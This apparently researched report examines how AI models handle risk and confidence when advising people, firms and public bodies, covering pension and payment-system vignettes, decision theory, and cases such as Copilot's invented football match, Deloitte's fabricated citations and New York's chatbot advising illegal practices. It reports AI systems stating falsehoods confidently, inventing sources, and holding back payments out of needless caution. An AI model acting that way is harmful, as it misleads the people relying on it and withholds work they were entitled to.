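Caution may be reasonable even when each additional unit of a good is worth as much as the last. In *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, Thoma describes a patient who values every year of life equally and can either lose two years for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 18. The gamble is slightly better on average, with an expected loss of 1.8 years. Thoma finds both choices reasonable, because people may differ in how much weight they give to the worst outcome as well as in what they value.

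Many moral philosophers, however, assume that a rational person maximises the average of whatever they value, and Thoma observes that AI designers usually aim for the same thing. On that view, the patient should take the 10% risk.

### The pension fund

These arguments apply to a realistic decision in a vignette by Mikaelson and colleagues, in which the model manages a pension fund for schoolteachers and must choose between two investments for the next decade. In one trial, the first investment returned a sure 6% a year, and the second, a growth fund, had an equal chance of returning 12% or 2% a year. Claude Opus 5 chose the sure 6%. (The researchers varied the sure rate between trials, and the prompt they print gives 5.5%.)

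Over ten years, the sure fund multiplies the money by 1.06¹⁰ = 1.79. The growth fund multiplies it by 1.12¹⁰ = 3.11 or 1.02¹⁰ = 1.22, an average of 2.16. Choosing the sure fund therefore lowers the average final value by 17%.

For each option, the table shows the guaranteed growth factor that an investor would consider equally good. For logarithmic utility, the growth fund's figure is √(3.11 × 1.22) = 1.95. For a relative risk aversion of 2, it is 2 / (1/3.11 + 1/1.22) = 1.75.

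| Relative risk aversion | Sure fund | Growth fund | Half in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (risk neutral) | 1.79 | 2.16 | 1.98 |
| 1 (logarithmic utility) | 1.79 | 1.95 | 1.92 |
| 2 | 1.79 | 1.75 | 1.86 |

An investor with logarithmic utility would still choose the growth fund, but one with a relative risk aversion above about 1.8 would choose the sure fund. Claude Opus 5's choice is therefore defensible, but it isn't the only reasonable one. The comparison is also sensitive to the sure rate. At 5.5%, the sure fund would grow by a factor of only 1.71, and even an investor with a risk aversion of 2 would prefer the growth fund.

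It is hard to say which of these investors is typical. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite a lottery experiment in which people's relative risk aversion centred on 0.3 to 0.5, a level at which an investor would prefer the growth fund. But those prizes were small compared with a pension, and people tend to be more cautious when the stakes are high.

Claude Opus 5 calculated the growth factors correctly and acknowledged that the growth fund was worth more on average. It also worked out a typical growth rate of 6.9% a year, the figure that matters to an investor with logarithmic utility, but judged the advantage over 6% too small to justify the risk. Its main reason was that a pension fund owes its members fixed payments, so the aim should be "maximizing the probability of meeting those obligations" instead of the average return.

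This can be a good reason, but whether it favours the sure fund depends on the return the pension fund needs, which the vignette doesn't give. If the pension fund needs 4% a year to pay its pensions, the sure fund always earns enough and the growth fund does so only half the time. If it needs 7%, the sure fund will fall short and only the growth fund could earn enough. A bank or a company close to insolvency can face the same choice.

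Claude Opus 5 also cited the manager's legal duty to act prudently for teachers who had not agreed to the risk. That supports caution, although the teachers also lose out if their fund earns less than it could. The model wrote that a mixture of investments would probably be better than either fund alone if the rules allowed it. The table supports this for the investor with a risk aversion of 2, who would prefer to put half the money in each fund.

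The growth fund is so risky because a single coin toss fixes its return for the whole decade. If a separate toss each year set that year's return at 12% or 2%, good and bad years would partly cancel out. The investor with a risk aversion of 2 would then value the growth fund at 1.92 instead of 1.75 and choose it over the sure fund.

### Unknown odds

Leonard Savage's theory of rational choice rules out ambiguity aversion. In it, a rational chooser assigns a probability to every event, guessing if necessary, and then treats the guess like known odds. In Ellsberg's 90-ball urn, someone who knows nothing about the mix of black and yellow balls might give black a one-third chance, the same as red. A bet on black would then be better than a bet on red if it paid even slightly more.

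In 1989, the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule that allows for ambiguity aversion. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, call it the most popular model of its kind. The chooser considers a whole set of possible probabilities, C, and judges each bet f by its worst case:

V(f) = the minimum, over all P in C, of the expected utility of f under P

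This is known as the maxmin rule, because the chooser picks the bet with the highest minimum. In Ellsberg's urn, C could include every chance of black from 0 to 2/3. If utility is proportional to money, the $100 bets have these values:

| Bet | Worst case | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Red | The chance is always 1/3 | $33.33 |
| Black | No black balls | $0 |
| Red or yellow | No yellow balls | $33.33 |
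| Black or yellow | The chance is always 2/3 | $66.67 |

The rule selects red in the first choice and black or yellow in the second, as people often do. But with such a wide range for the chance of black, the rule gives a bet on black no value, even if it pays $1 million. With a narrower range, in which the chance of black is at least 25%, the chooser will switch from red to black once black pays more than $133.

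Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that ambiguity aversion leads to absurd choices when people receive information over time. Suppose someone who follows the maxmin rule holds a ticket that pays $100 if a yellow ball is drawn from the urn, and can add either red or black for free. They plan to add black, because the chance of drawing black or yellow is known to be 2/3.

Now a friend offers to tell them whether the ball is yellow before they choose. If it is not, the chance of red is 1/3 in the worst case, while the chance of black is still zero in the worst case. They would therefore choose red and end up with a bet on red or yellow, which they value at only $33.33 in advance. If they foresaw this, they would pay up to $33.33 to stop the friend from telling them, even though the information is free and they could ignore it.

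A person with the yellow ticket could avoid the problem by sticking to their plan to bet on black. But a person without the ticket would have planned to bet on red. Once both learn that the ball is not yellow, the ticket is worthless and they face the same choice. If each follows their original plan, their bets differ only because one of them bought the ticket, which is the sunk-cost fallacy.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein suggest that people avoid unknown odds out of a habit that is useful in other situations. Suspicion is sensible if the person offering a bet can influence the odds. For example, a company should be wary of buying a business whose owner knows much more about its problems. But nobody has rigged the demand for a new product, so the same suspicion could lead a company to miss a good opportunity.

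Opponents of Al-Najjar and Weinstein can point out that people often stand by their choices. The two accept Gilboa and Schmeidler's test, which counts a choice as rational if the person does not regret it after seeing it analysed. Most people who get the Linda problem wrong are embarrassed when someone explains the answer, but Savage and some of Ellsberg's respondents kept their preferences. Al-Najjar and Weinstein reply that people should also consider consequences such as paying to avoid information. In their *Rejoinder* (2009), though, they concede that the standard approach does not explain what makes a belief reasonable. For example, someone who assigns black a one-third chance out of ignorance has no evidence for that figure.

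Even if the maxmin rule is rational, it may not describe what ambiguity-averse people do. In the experiment by Kuzmics and colleagues, two balls would be drawn from the urn with the unknown mix of green and yellow, shown to people and put back. Before the draws, people had to decide how they would bet after each possible result. Most chose white, with its 49% chance, whenever the two draws had different colours.

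They could have done better by betting on the colour that came up first. Green then yellow is as likely as yellow then green, so this plan works like a coin toss between the two colours and wins 50% of the time whatever the mix. In total, 18 of the 27 participants chose plans that were worse than another available plan for practically every possible mix. Neither the maxmin rule nor the other standard theories of ambiguity aversion can justify those choices.

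The same trick works for anyone who can choose which colour to bet on in a two-colour urn. People often don't have that choice in real decisions. For example, a company can launch a product but usually can't bet on its failure.

### Whose attitude should an assistant adopt?

If several attitudes to risk are reasonable, an assistant needs some basis for choosing one. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two broad approaches. A proxy agent imitates its user's attitude. An off-the-shelf tool has an attitude set by its developer, and users choose from a menu of such tools, much as savers choose between conservative and aggressive portfolios. Developers could also combine the approaches, for example by building an assistant that follows its user's attitude but rules out reckless choices.

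Which approach is better depends partly on why people care about risk. Suppose a cautious saver learns that an adviser gambled with their retirement money and happened to win. The saver has lost nothing if they care only about the money, but the adviser has wronged them if they also mind having their savings put at risk.

Thoma argues that the same decision can look different to a user and to a developer. A rescue centre can either save one person for certain or take a 50% chance of saving three. Many people would choose the certain rescue if they faced this decision once, and Thoma considers that reasonable. But a developer who programs the response to 100 such emergencies is choosing between 100 lives for certain and 150 on average. The riskier policy has less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer people. (The exact figure is about 0.04%.)

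To a developer, refusing the gamble looks far too cautious. But a developer who always maximises the average outcome will sometimes impose decisions that the people involved would have rejected. Thoma concludes that both approaches have serious drawbacks, and that designers have to decide whose perspective counts in each setting.

The developer's argument is weaker for personal savings. If a million savers each took the growth fund and their results were independent, their total wealth would almost certainly be higher than with the sure fund. But about half of them would end up with 1.22 times their money instead of 1.79, and the winners would not compensate them. If every saver had a relative risk aversion of 2, average utility would be lower than with the sure fund. Having many savers therefore doesn't remove the reason for caution that comes from the diminishing value of money. The results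 may also not be independent, since one market crash can hit every saver at once.

An assistant often doesn't know its user's attitude to risk. Buchak argues that in such cases one should assume the most cautious reasonable attitude. For example, a driver who discovers broken seat belts needs the passengers' permission to drive anyway, but not to repair the belts and arrive late. Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 become more cautious when choosing for a person, so they come closer to this principle than GPT-5.6 Sol does.

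Clatterbuck and colleagues object that this counts losses as harms but ignores missed gains. A client whose adviser is too cautious also loses the chance of a higher income. The objection seems strongest for savings, where losses and missed gains are both measured in money, and weakest for seat belts, where skipping the belt risks an injury and fastening it risks a delay.

### Why overconfidence is different

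None of these arguments justifies overconfidence, because it distorts the information people need to make good choices, whatever their attitude to risk. Suppose a chatbot is 70% confident in its forecast that the growth fund will return 12%, but such forecasts come true only half the time. An investor with a relative risk aversion of 2 who believed the chatbot would value the growth fund at 2.12 and choose it. At the correct probability of 50%, the same investor would value the fund at 1.75, so by their own standards they should have taken the sure 1.79.

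Underconfidence can do similar damage. If the chatbot gave the forecast a 30% chance, an investor with logarithmic utility would value the growth fund at 1.61 instead of the correct 1.95, and would take the sure fund.

Overconfidence is also a mistake by the test of regret. An investor may sensibly keep the sure fund after seeing the pension arithmetic, but someone who learns that only 60% of their "90% certain" answers were right has no good reason to keep saying 90%. A person who wants extra protection against failure can demand a higher chance of success before acting, but that works only if the stated chance is accurate.

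## What happens when managers and firms rely on this advice?

Several experiments have found that people who consult a chatbot often adopt its answer and become more confident, whether or not the answer is right. There is less evidence on how cautious models are with a firm's money, and the results are more mixed. One model held back payments in case of a very unlikely emergency, while trading programs built on chatbots took too little risk in rising markets and too much in falling ones. Many firms using the same model could also make the same mistake at once, but this risk is still mostly hypothetical.

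### Forecasting Nvidia's share price

In an experiment published in *Harvard Business Review* in 2025, more than 300 managers and executives looked at a chart of the chipmaker Nvidia's recent share price and privately forecast the price one month ahead. The researchers then randomly assigned them either to discuss the stock in small groups or to consult ChatGPT alone, and asked for a second forecast (Çelebi, 2025, *AI made executives worse at stock picking*).

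The two groups started with similar forecasts. Those who consulted ChatGPT raised theirs by an average of $5.11, while those who talked to colleagues lowered theirs by $2.20. A month later, the ChatGPT group's second forecasts proved less accurate than their first, while the discussion group's proved more accurate. Çelebi doesn't give the size of the errors or of the two groups.

The change in forecasts is better evidence than the change in accuracy. All the forecasts were about one stock, Nvidia, so the accuracy result depends on very few price movements. If the price had ended well above the forecasts, the same advice from ChatGPT would have made people more accurate.

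The measure of confidence is also indirect. The researchers treated a forecast with decimals, such as $131.45, as a sign of overconfidence. Such forecasts became more common after participants consulted ChatGPT and less common after discussion, but some participants may have copied a figure from ChatGPT. Asking for a range that should contain the price 90% of the time would have tested their confidence more directly.

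ChatGPT had no live market data in this experiment, and its optimism fits what other researchers have found. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models expect recent trends in a stock's returns to continue, although individual stocks' returns tend to reverse. The models' forecasts were too optimistic on average, and their ranges were too narrow. According to Markus' Academy's *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases* (2026), a summary of a talk by Green, changing the prompt reduced the extrapolation only modestly. A manager who shows a chatbot a rising price chart will therefore probably get a forecast that is too high, with a range that is too narrow.

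### Judging an answer by its explanation

A manager who can't check an answer has to judge it by its explanation. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people do this. The 301 participants read answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 or GPT-4o mini, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence, which they calculated from token probabilities.

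In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the models' internal confidence was higher for the right answer about 75% to 78% of the time. Participants' confidence was higher for the right answer only 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models had useful information about which of their answers were doubtful, but their explanations conveyed very little of it. On multiple-choice questions, participants also overestimated the models' accuracy.

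In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. The shortest version contained only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure", while the long versions had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

People did respond to expressions of doubt. Their estimates were closer to the truth for explanations whose wording matched the model's internal confidence. Their own answers did not improve, however, because they rarely knew enough to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. A warning that an answer is doubtful is therefore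 most useful to a firm that can pass the question to someone who knows more.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) ran a similar test with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They showed high school graduates difficult problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with the model's answers, half of which were wrong. Each of five groups of 25 people saw a different kind of explanation. The table gives the shares of right and wrong answers that people accepted, calculated from the study's results.

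| What people saw with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them. The figures only partly support this. Seeing the full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong answers by only 2. People who saw it judged 60.4% of the answers correctly, the same share as those who saw arguments on both sides. Acceptance of wrong answers was lowest among people who saw arguments on both sides, but each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so a difference of 5 or 6 points could easily be due to chance.

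### When the advice is wrong

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) used hidden instructions to control whether a chatbot was right. Across three experiments, 1,372 people answered reasoning questions, and most could consult the chatbot. In the first experiment, people with access to the chatbot were 25 percentage points more accurate than people without it when it was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'* reports that participants accepted 93% of the chatbot's right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Their confidence was 11.7% higher than that of people who worked without it.

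Relying on a chatbot can still make people more accurate overall. If a chatbot is right with probability p, and the two effects stay the same size, access to it changes average accuracy by 25p − 15(1 − p) points, which is positive whenever p is above 37.5%. A manager who relies on a good model can therefore be more accurate on average but still be badly misled in particular cases, with no drop in confidence as a warning.

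Wrong advice also makes people less willing to admit that they don't know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people in five experiments about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. The researchers chose details that the chatbot nearly always got wrong. In the second study, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and lost nothing for saying "I don't know".

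| | Said "I don't know" | Right answers | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 17% | 28% | 29.6 |
| AI available, no payment | 1% | 10% | 75.9 |
| No AI, payment | 21% | 33% | 37.7 |
| AI available, payment | 2% | 17% | 73.5 |

If confidence is read as a percentage, it roughly matched accuracy without AI and exceeded it by more than 55 percentage points with AI. If the share of right answers is calculated over all questions, paid participants lost about 1.3 cents per question without AI and 6.4 cents with it, while answering "I don't know" every time would have lost them nothing.

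Payment made people consult the chatbot slightly less often, 4.93 times in six questions instead of 5.44. In a later experiment, the advice appeared automatically, as it does in many search engines and office programs. Among unpaid participants, 1% of replies were "I don't know", compared with 35% without advice.

The results measure how people respond to wrong advice, not how often they would get it, because Marcoccia and colleagues chose a model that nearly always failed on these questions. GPT-5.5 and other leading models often answered them correctly, although all three that the researchers checked failed on the hardest question.

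People can learn to distrust a bad adviser, but only if they find out when it was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed five questions, one after another, with a chatbot that the researchers had told which answer to argue for. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, a chatbot with a record of good advice persuaded them 67% of the time, and one with a record of bad advice 21%. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so the chatbot that was always wrong persuaded people at least as often. In a separate experiment with feedback, people followed chatbots 83% of the time and human advisers 65%.

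Managers often get little feedback of this kind. A company that enters a new market on a chatbot's advice may wait years to learn whether the advice was good. If it stays out, it may never learn, because nobody records the profit it would have made. Excessive caution can therefore go unnoticed for much longer than overconfident forecasts, which are eventually checked against results.

*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which people's confidence in their own judgement followed the confidence that an AI system expressed. The effect continued after the system was gone, and immediate feedback reduced it but did not eliminate it. In another experiment it describes, simply knowing that advice came from an AI could lead people to rely on it too much in risky decisions, even against their own interests. This suggests that a model's attitude to risk, as well as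 its factual errors, could influence managers.

### Holding back payments

Banks have to keep enough money available each day to make large payments to one another. Holding too little can delay an urgent payment, while holding too much ties up money that could earn a return elsewhere. In *AI agents for cash management in payment systems*, a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, Aldasoro and Desai (2025) tested how OpenAI's reasoning model o3 handles this trade-off.

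In the first scenario, the bank had a balance of $10 and two $1 payments to make, and an urgent $10 payment might arrive in the next period. The model held back both small payments in all ten runs, whether the chance of an urgent payment was 50% or 0.5%. Even at 0.1%, it held them back in seven of ten runs. Scaling the amounts up to billions made no difference.

Aldasoro and Desai did not measure what this caution would cost, and the first prompt gives no cost for delay. Their third scenario sets it at 1% for an ordinary payment and 1.5% for an urgent one. At those rates, delaying the two small payments would cost 2 cents and delaying the urgent one would cost 15 cents, so waiting would be worthwhile only if the chance of an urgent payment was above 2/15, or about 13%. If the chance was 0.5%, the bank would spend 2 cents to avoid an expected loss of less than a tenth of a cent.

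But if delaying the small payments costs nothing, it is right to hold them back, however unlikely the urgent payment is. The result therefore shows that o3 is cautious when nobody states the costs, but not that it would waste a bank's money.

In the second scenario, o3 made a clearer mistake. The bank had $10, payments of $1 and $2 waiting, a 90% chance of receiving $2 and a 50% chance of an urgent $10 payment in the next period. In nine of ten runs, o3 sent the $1 payment and held back the $2 one. Sending the $2 payment instead would have delayed less money and been just as safe. With either choice, the bank could make the urgent payment if the incoming $2 arrived, but would have too little ($9 or $8) if it didn't.

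In the third scenario, o3 had to decide how much money to set aside at a cost of 1.5%, and it chose $5 in eight runs and more in the other two. $5 was a good choice because another $5 would have cost 7.5 cents, and the bank would have needed it less than 2% of the time. o3 did well when it had the costs to calculate with, as most of the newest models do in simple gambles. Aldasoro and Desai got consistent results when they repeated key scenarios with GPT-5.

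### Managing investments

Trading programs built on chatbots have been bad at deciding when to take risks. Li, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, tested two of them, FinMem and FinAgent, on American share prices over two decades. Earlier studies had reported large profits, but typically over short periods and for a few famous stocks. Li and colleagues used a much wider selection that included companies later removed from the stock exchange, and deducted trading fees. The table compares the programs' average annual returns with those from buying and holding the same stocks.

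| | Randomly chosen stocks | Stocks chosen for strong past returns |
|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | 6.7% | 9.9% |
| FinMem | −0.1% | 3.6% |
| FinAgent | 4.5% | 14.0% |

FinAgent earned more than buy and hold on the second set of stocks. But by the Sharpe ratio, a standard measure of return relative to risk, buy and hold beat both programs on both sets.

Li and colleagues describe the programs as too conservative in rising markets and too aggressive in falling ones. General risk aversion can't explain both, because an investor who always keeps some money in cash earns less when prices rise but also loses less when they fall. These programs missed gains and still had heavy losses, which suggests bad timing. They ran on models from the GPT-4o generation, and their results also depend on the software around the model, so the results are weak evidence of how a leading model of late 2026 would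 invest.

Newer chatbots still made basic errors when asked for investment advice. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk, 2026), a working paper from Spain's securities regulator, tested ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity. The models got financial concepts wrong, carried mistakes from one step to the next and relied on outdated or invented information. With suitable guidance and supervision, though, the models could beat the market.

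### The same mistake at many firms

A model shared by many firms can be more dangerous than individual managers with the same error rate. Suppose that ten lenders each wrongly reject 20% of creditworthy applicants. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same creditworthy person is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If all ten follow the same model and it gives them the same answer, the chance is one in five. Each lender's error rate is the same in both cases, so a lender that checked only its own decisions would not notice the difference.

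The same applies to forecasts. If n firms' errors each have a standard deviation of σ, and each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the error in their average forecast has a standard deviation of

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

With 100 firms and a standard deviation of 10% in each firm's forecast error, the average forecast is typically off by about 1% if the errors are independent, but by about 7% if the correlation between them is 0.5. Adding more firms hardly helps in the second case, because averaging doesn't remove the part of the error that the firms share.

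Managers' errors are already correlated, because managers read the same news, attend similar business schools and share human biases such as risk aversion. The important question is how much a shared model would add to this correlation. Firms that use the same model may also get different answers, because they give it different information and its replies vary from run to run.

Some errors are specific to one model. Boing Boing's *Harvard: ChatGPT has a "foreign bias" on stock picks* describes a Harvard Business School study in which ChatGPT and DeepSeek assessed about 5,000 Chinese companies. ChatGPT's price forecasts were 12.5% higher than DeepSeek's, and its forecast errors were 13% larger. The researchers think this is because ChatGPT's training data contained little of the negative coverage of these companies in Chinese media. Investors who all relied on ChatGPT would therefore tend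 to overvalue the same companies, while a group that used both models would be less exposed to this error. The study did not measure how investors used the forecasts.

In payment systems, caution that makes sense for one bank can harm all of them. Suppose two banks each have $10 and owe each other $2, and each might have to make an urgent $10 payment later. If both pay now, each still has $10 for an urgent payment. If both wait, as o3 did, both payments are late and neither bank is any safer. Aldasoro and Desai note that in extreme cases such delays can bring a payment system to a standstill. They also warn that widespread use of similar systems could synchronise firms' behaviour and make markets less stable, but they tested only one model acting for one bank.

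The International Monetary Fund has also warned that AI agents relying on similar models and signals could act in unison and put the financial system under stress, according to Payment Expert's *IMF argues against AI payments* (2026). The IMF says the use of such agents in payments is still experimental, so its warning describes a possible risk rather than reported losses.

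## What happens when public bodies rely on this advice?

Several public bodies have acted on confident wrong answers from AI systems, or passed them on to citizens. In three well-documented cases, people outside the organisation exposed errors that its staff had let through. In tests, ordinary chatbots almost never declined to answer questions about British public services, even when their answers were poor. Researchers know much less about the effects of caution, and the evidence that models might make official decisions too timid comes from vignettes and simulations.

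### A football match that never took place

When the English football club Aston Villa hosted Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham on 6 November 2025, the Israeli club's supporters were not allowed to attend. West Midlands Police had recommended the ban. In a written report defending the ban, the force stated that Maccabi's most recent match in the UK had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but that match never took place.

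The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told inspectors and MPs that the force had not used AI. But another interviewee told the inspectors that the match came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, according to Cooke's (2026) *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*. Guildford later admitted this in a letter to MPs, quoted in PC Gamer's *UK police apologise to parliament*.

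The force had an intelligence unit that could have checked the claim, but some of the report's material never went through it. The report then went to a safety advisory group, which advised the city council, so the group received an unchecked search result as police intelligence. According to Local Government Lawyer, the council made the final decision and relied on advice from the group and the police.

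The false match did not cause the original ban, which the advisory group recommended on 16 October. The report containing the match is dated 24 October, when the group met to reconsider. Cooke believes the commanders already had the report's inaccuracies in mind when they recommended the ban, but links only the West Ham match to Copilot. The report had at least seven other errors. For example, it gave the number of Dutch officers deployed at an earlier Maccabi match as 5,000. Dutch commanders told the inspectors that they had deployed 1,200, and that the 5,000 figure referred to a different match, in Paris.

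Copilot therefore added a false fact to a case that the police had already overstated. Cooke attributes the overstatement partly to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes. Presenting a non-existent match as real is consistent with overconfidence, although it is impossible to tell whether Copilot included a warning without its original reply. The caution in this case came from the police, who chose the option that avoided disorder on the day and, in Cooke's view, failed to foresee its long-term consequences.

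The Home Secretary told Parliament that she had no confidence in Guildford, West Midlands News reports. In *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), MPs on the Home Affairs Committee accused the force of failing to carry out "even basic due diligence", according to LBC. By August 2026 Guildford had left the post, and the police watchdog, the IOPC, was investigating five people. One was a staff member who allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The watchdog had not yet decided whether anyone had a case to answer.

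The use of AI in other police work has raised similar concerns. In June, police in England and Wales paused the use of AI in court statements because of doubts about accuracy, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Police Were Found Using AI in Court Statements* (2026). In October, TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot* (2026) reported that a senior detective was under investigation for allegedly using Copilot to make decisions in criminal cases.

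### Invented sources in a welfare review

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consultancy Deloitte to review a system that automatically penalises jobseekers. According to the department's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), Deloitte checked the system against policy, business rules and IT. The report, published on 4 July 2025, cited academic papers that do not exist and included a made-up quotation from a federal court judgment (Paoli, 2025).

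Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI* (2025) reports that the academic Christopher Rudge identified the report's errors as AI hallucinations and that Deloitte admitted using generative AI. The department seems to have learned of the problem from the press. In emails released by DEWR, a senior official forwards a journalist's questions to Deloitte and asks for a reply the same day. In other emails from the release, the journalist asks on 27 August about court cases cited in the report.

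Deloitte (2025) apologised on 14 October, more than three months after publication. CFO Dive reports that it refunded just over A$97,000, or 22%, of a contract worth about A$440,000.

This is also a case of overconfidence, because the text presented invented sources as real instead of leaving a gap. A false reference can be more harmful than an ordinary mistake, since readers tend to assume that whoever cites a judgment has read it. It is also easier to catch than a wrong forecast, because anyone can look up a paper immediately instead of having to wait for the forecast date.

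The invented sources do not prove that Deloitte's conclusions were wrong. City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report* notes that the review found widespread problems with the penalty system, and those problems may well exist. But a jobseeker who wanted to use the review to challenge a penalty would need its legal references to be real.

### Wrong advice to New York's businesses

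In October 2023, New York City launched a chatbot to help business owners check the city's rules. Some of its answers would have led them to break the law. Wilkins's *Fight City Hall* quotes it telling employers, "you are allowed to take a portion of your worker's tips", which is illegal. It also told a shop owner, "yes, you can make your store cashless", although the city had banned cashless shops in 2020. According to VICE's *Zohran Mamdani Discontinues NYC’s Troubled Chatbot*, it advised landlords how to discriminate against tenants who receive federal housing support.

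Two news organisations, The Markup and THE CITY, exposed the errors in March 2024. Eric Adams, the mayor at the time, conceded that the answers were "wrong in some areas" but kept the chatbot online (Fortune, 2024). The city strengthened the warning on the page, which now told users to double-check every answer and not to treat any of them as legal advice (THE CITY, 2024). This defeated much of the chatbot's purpose, which was to save owners from having to look up the rules.

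The chatbot stayed online for almost two more years. In January 2026, The Markup's *Mamdani to Kill the NYC AI Chatbot* reported that the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, planned to close it as part of a search for savings. Mamdani called it "functionally unusable" and said it cost around half a million dollars, according to TechRadar's *Zohran Mamdani is set to kill off New York’s functionally unusable business*. VICE reports that it has since closed.

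These answers are overconfident and show none of the caution that people often attribute to chatbots. A risk-averse adviser would have told the owner not to take the tips until a lawyer had confirmed the rule. Wilkins also notes that the chatbot got the question about tips wrong because it misinterpreted information in its own reply, so access to the right information does not guarantee a correct answer.

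### Testing chatbots on British public services

Individual cases cannot show how often such errors happen, because errors that nobody notices never become news. Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) studied the problem more systematically in *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*. Working with the Open Data Institute, a British research organisation, they used a language model to generate 22,066 questions and answers from GOV.UK, the British government's website, on subjects such as benefits, tax and immigration. They put 7,355 of the questions to seven models and a sample of 500 to four OpenAI models.

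To score a reply, the researchers had a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, split it into separate claims and check each one against the expected answer. The score combines two measures. P is the share of the reply's claims that the expected answer supports. R is the number of supported claims divided by the number of facts in the expected answer, up to a maximum of 1. The score is then:

2PR / (P + R)

Suppose the expected answer contains 10 facts and the reply makes 12 claims, of which 9 are supported. P is 0.75, R is 0.9 and the score is 0.82. The table shows the results for four of the eleven models.

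| | Declined to answer | Average score | Median score | Claims beyond the number expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.4% | 0.87 | 0.92 | 16.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.2% | 0.85 | 0.92 | 6.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.2% | 0.81 | 0.96 | 14.2 |
| Kimi K2 | 1.4% | 0.75 | 0.86 | 5.7 |

GPT-5.2's median score is far above its average, so most of its replies were very good but a minority were very poor. Users had little warning of which they were getting, because the models almost never declined to answer. The measured refusal rates may even overstate how often they declined, since the software that detected refusals wrongly flagged about one valid answer in 150. Only Kimi K2's refusal rate was clearly above that level.

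Every question had an answer on GOV.UK, so a perfect chatbot would have declined none of them. The low refusal rate is a problem only because the models answered just as readily when they lacked the information to answer correctly.

The scores are also not percentages of correct answers, because a true claim counts against a model if the expected answer does not include it. This makes scores too low. But the small model that checked the claims may have been too lenient. Claude 4.5 Haiku's average score is possible only if the checker accepted at least 77% of its claims on average. For an expected answer with 10 facts, that would mean about 21 supported claims out of 27, which is hard to explain unless many of the claims overlapped. However, Majithia and colleagues found that a sample of 100 outputs largely agreed with human judgements.

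Asking for shorter answers may not help. When the researchers showed the models three sample answers, six models made fewer claims, and five of those six scored lower.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports many accurate answers, but also some outdated information presented as current. Several models also described rules that apply in only one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. A user in Scotland could therefore get an answer that is correct only in England, with nothing in its wording to suggest that they should check it.

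### A chatbot that declines more often

The British government's chatbot, GOV.UK Chat, uses Anthropic's Claude models but answers only from guidance on GOV.UK. It searches for relevant passages, then has the model write an answer from them. The government opened it to users of its mobile app in 2026 after two pilots, in which more than 10,000 people asked roughly 26,000 questions.

According to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), accuracy rose from 76% to 90%, and the chatbot now answers 88% of the questions that fall within its scope. If the 90% refers to the questions it answers, then out of every 100 questions within its scope:

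- it answers about 79 accurately;
- it answers about 9 inaccurately, often because part of the answer is missing;
- it leaves 12 unanswered.

GOV.UK Chat therefore declines to answer far more often than the models that Majithia and colleagues tested, although the questions were different. This is partly deliberate. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) explains that when the guidance doesn't fully cover a question, a partial answer or none at all is better than a misleading one.

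The model can follow this rule by checking whether the retrieved guidance covers the question, without having to judge its own knowledge. The version tested in October 2025 ran on Claude Sonnet 4, according to DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, an official record of the system. Avoiding self-assessment helps here because that model's stated confidence on ConfidenceBench was slightly less useful than a single fixed figure would have been.

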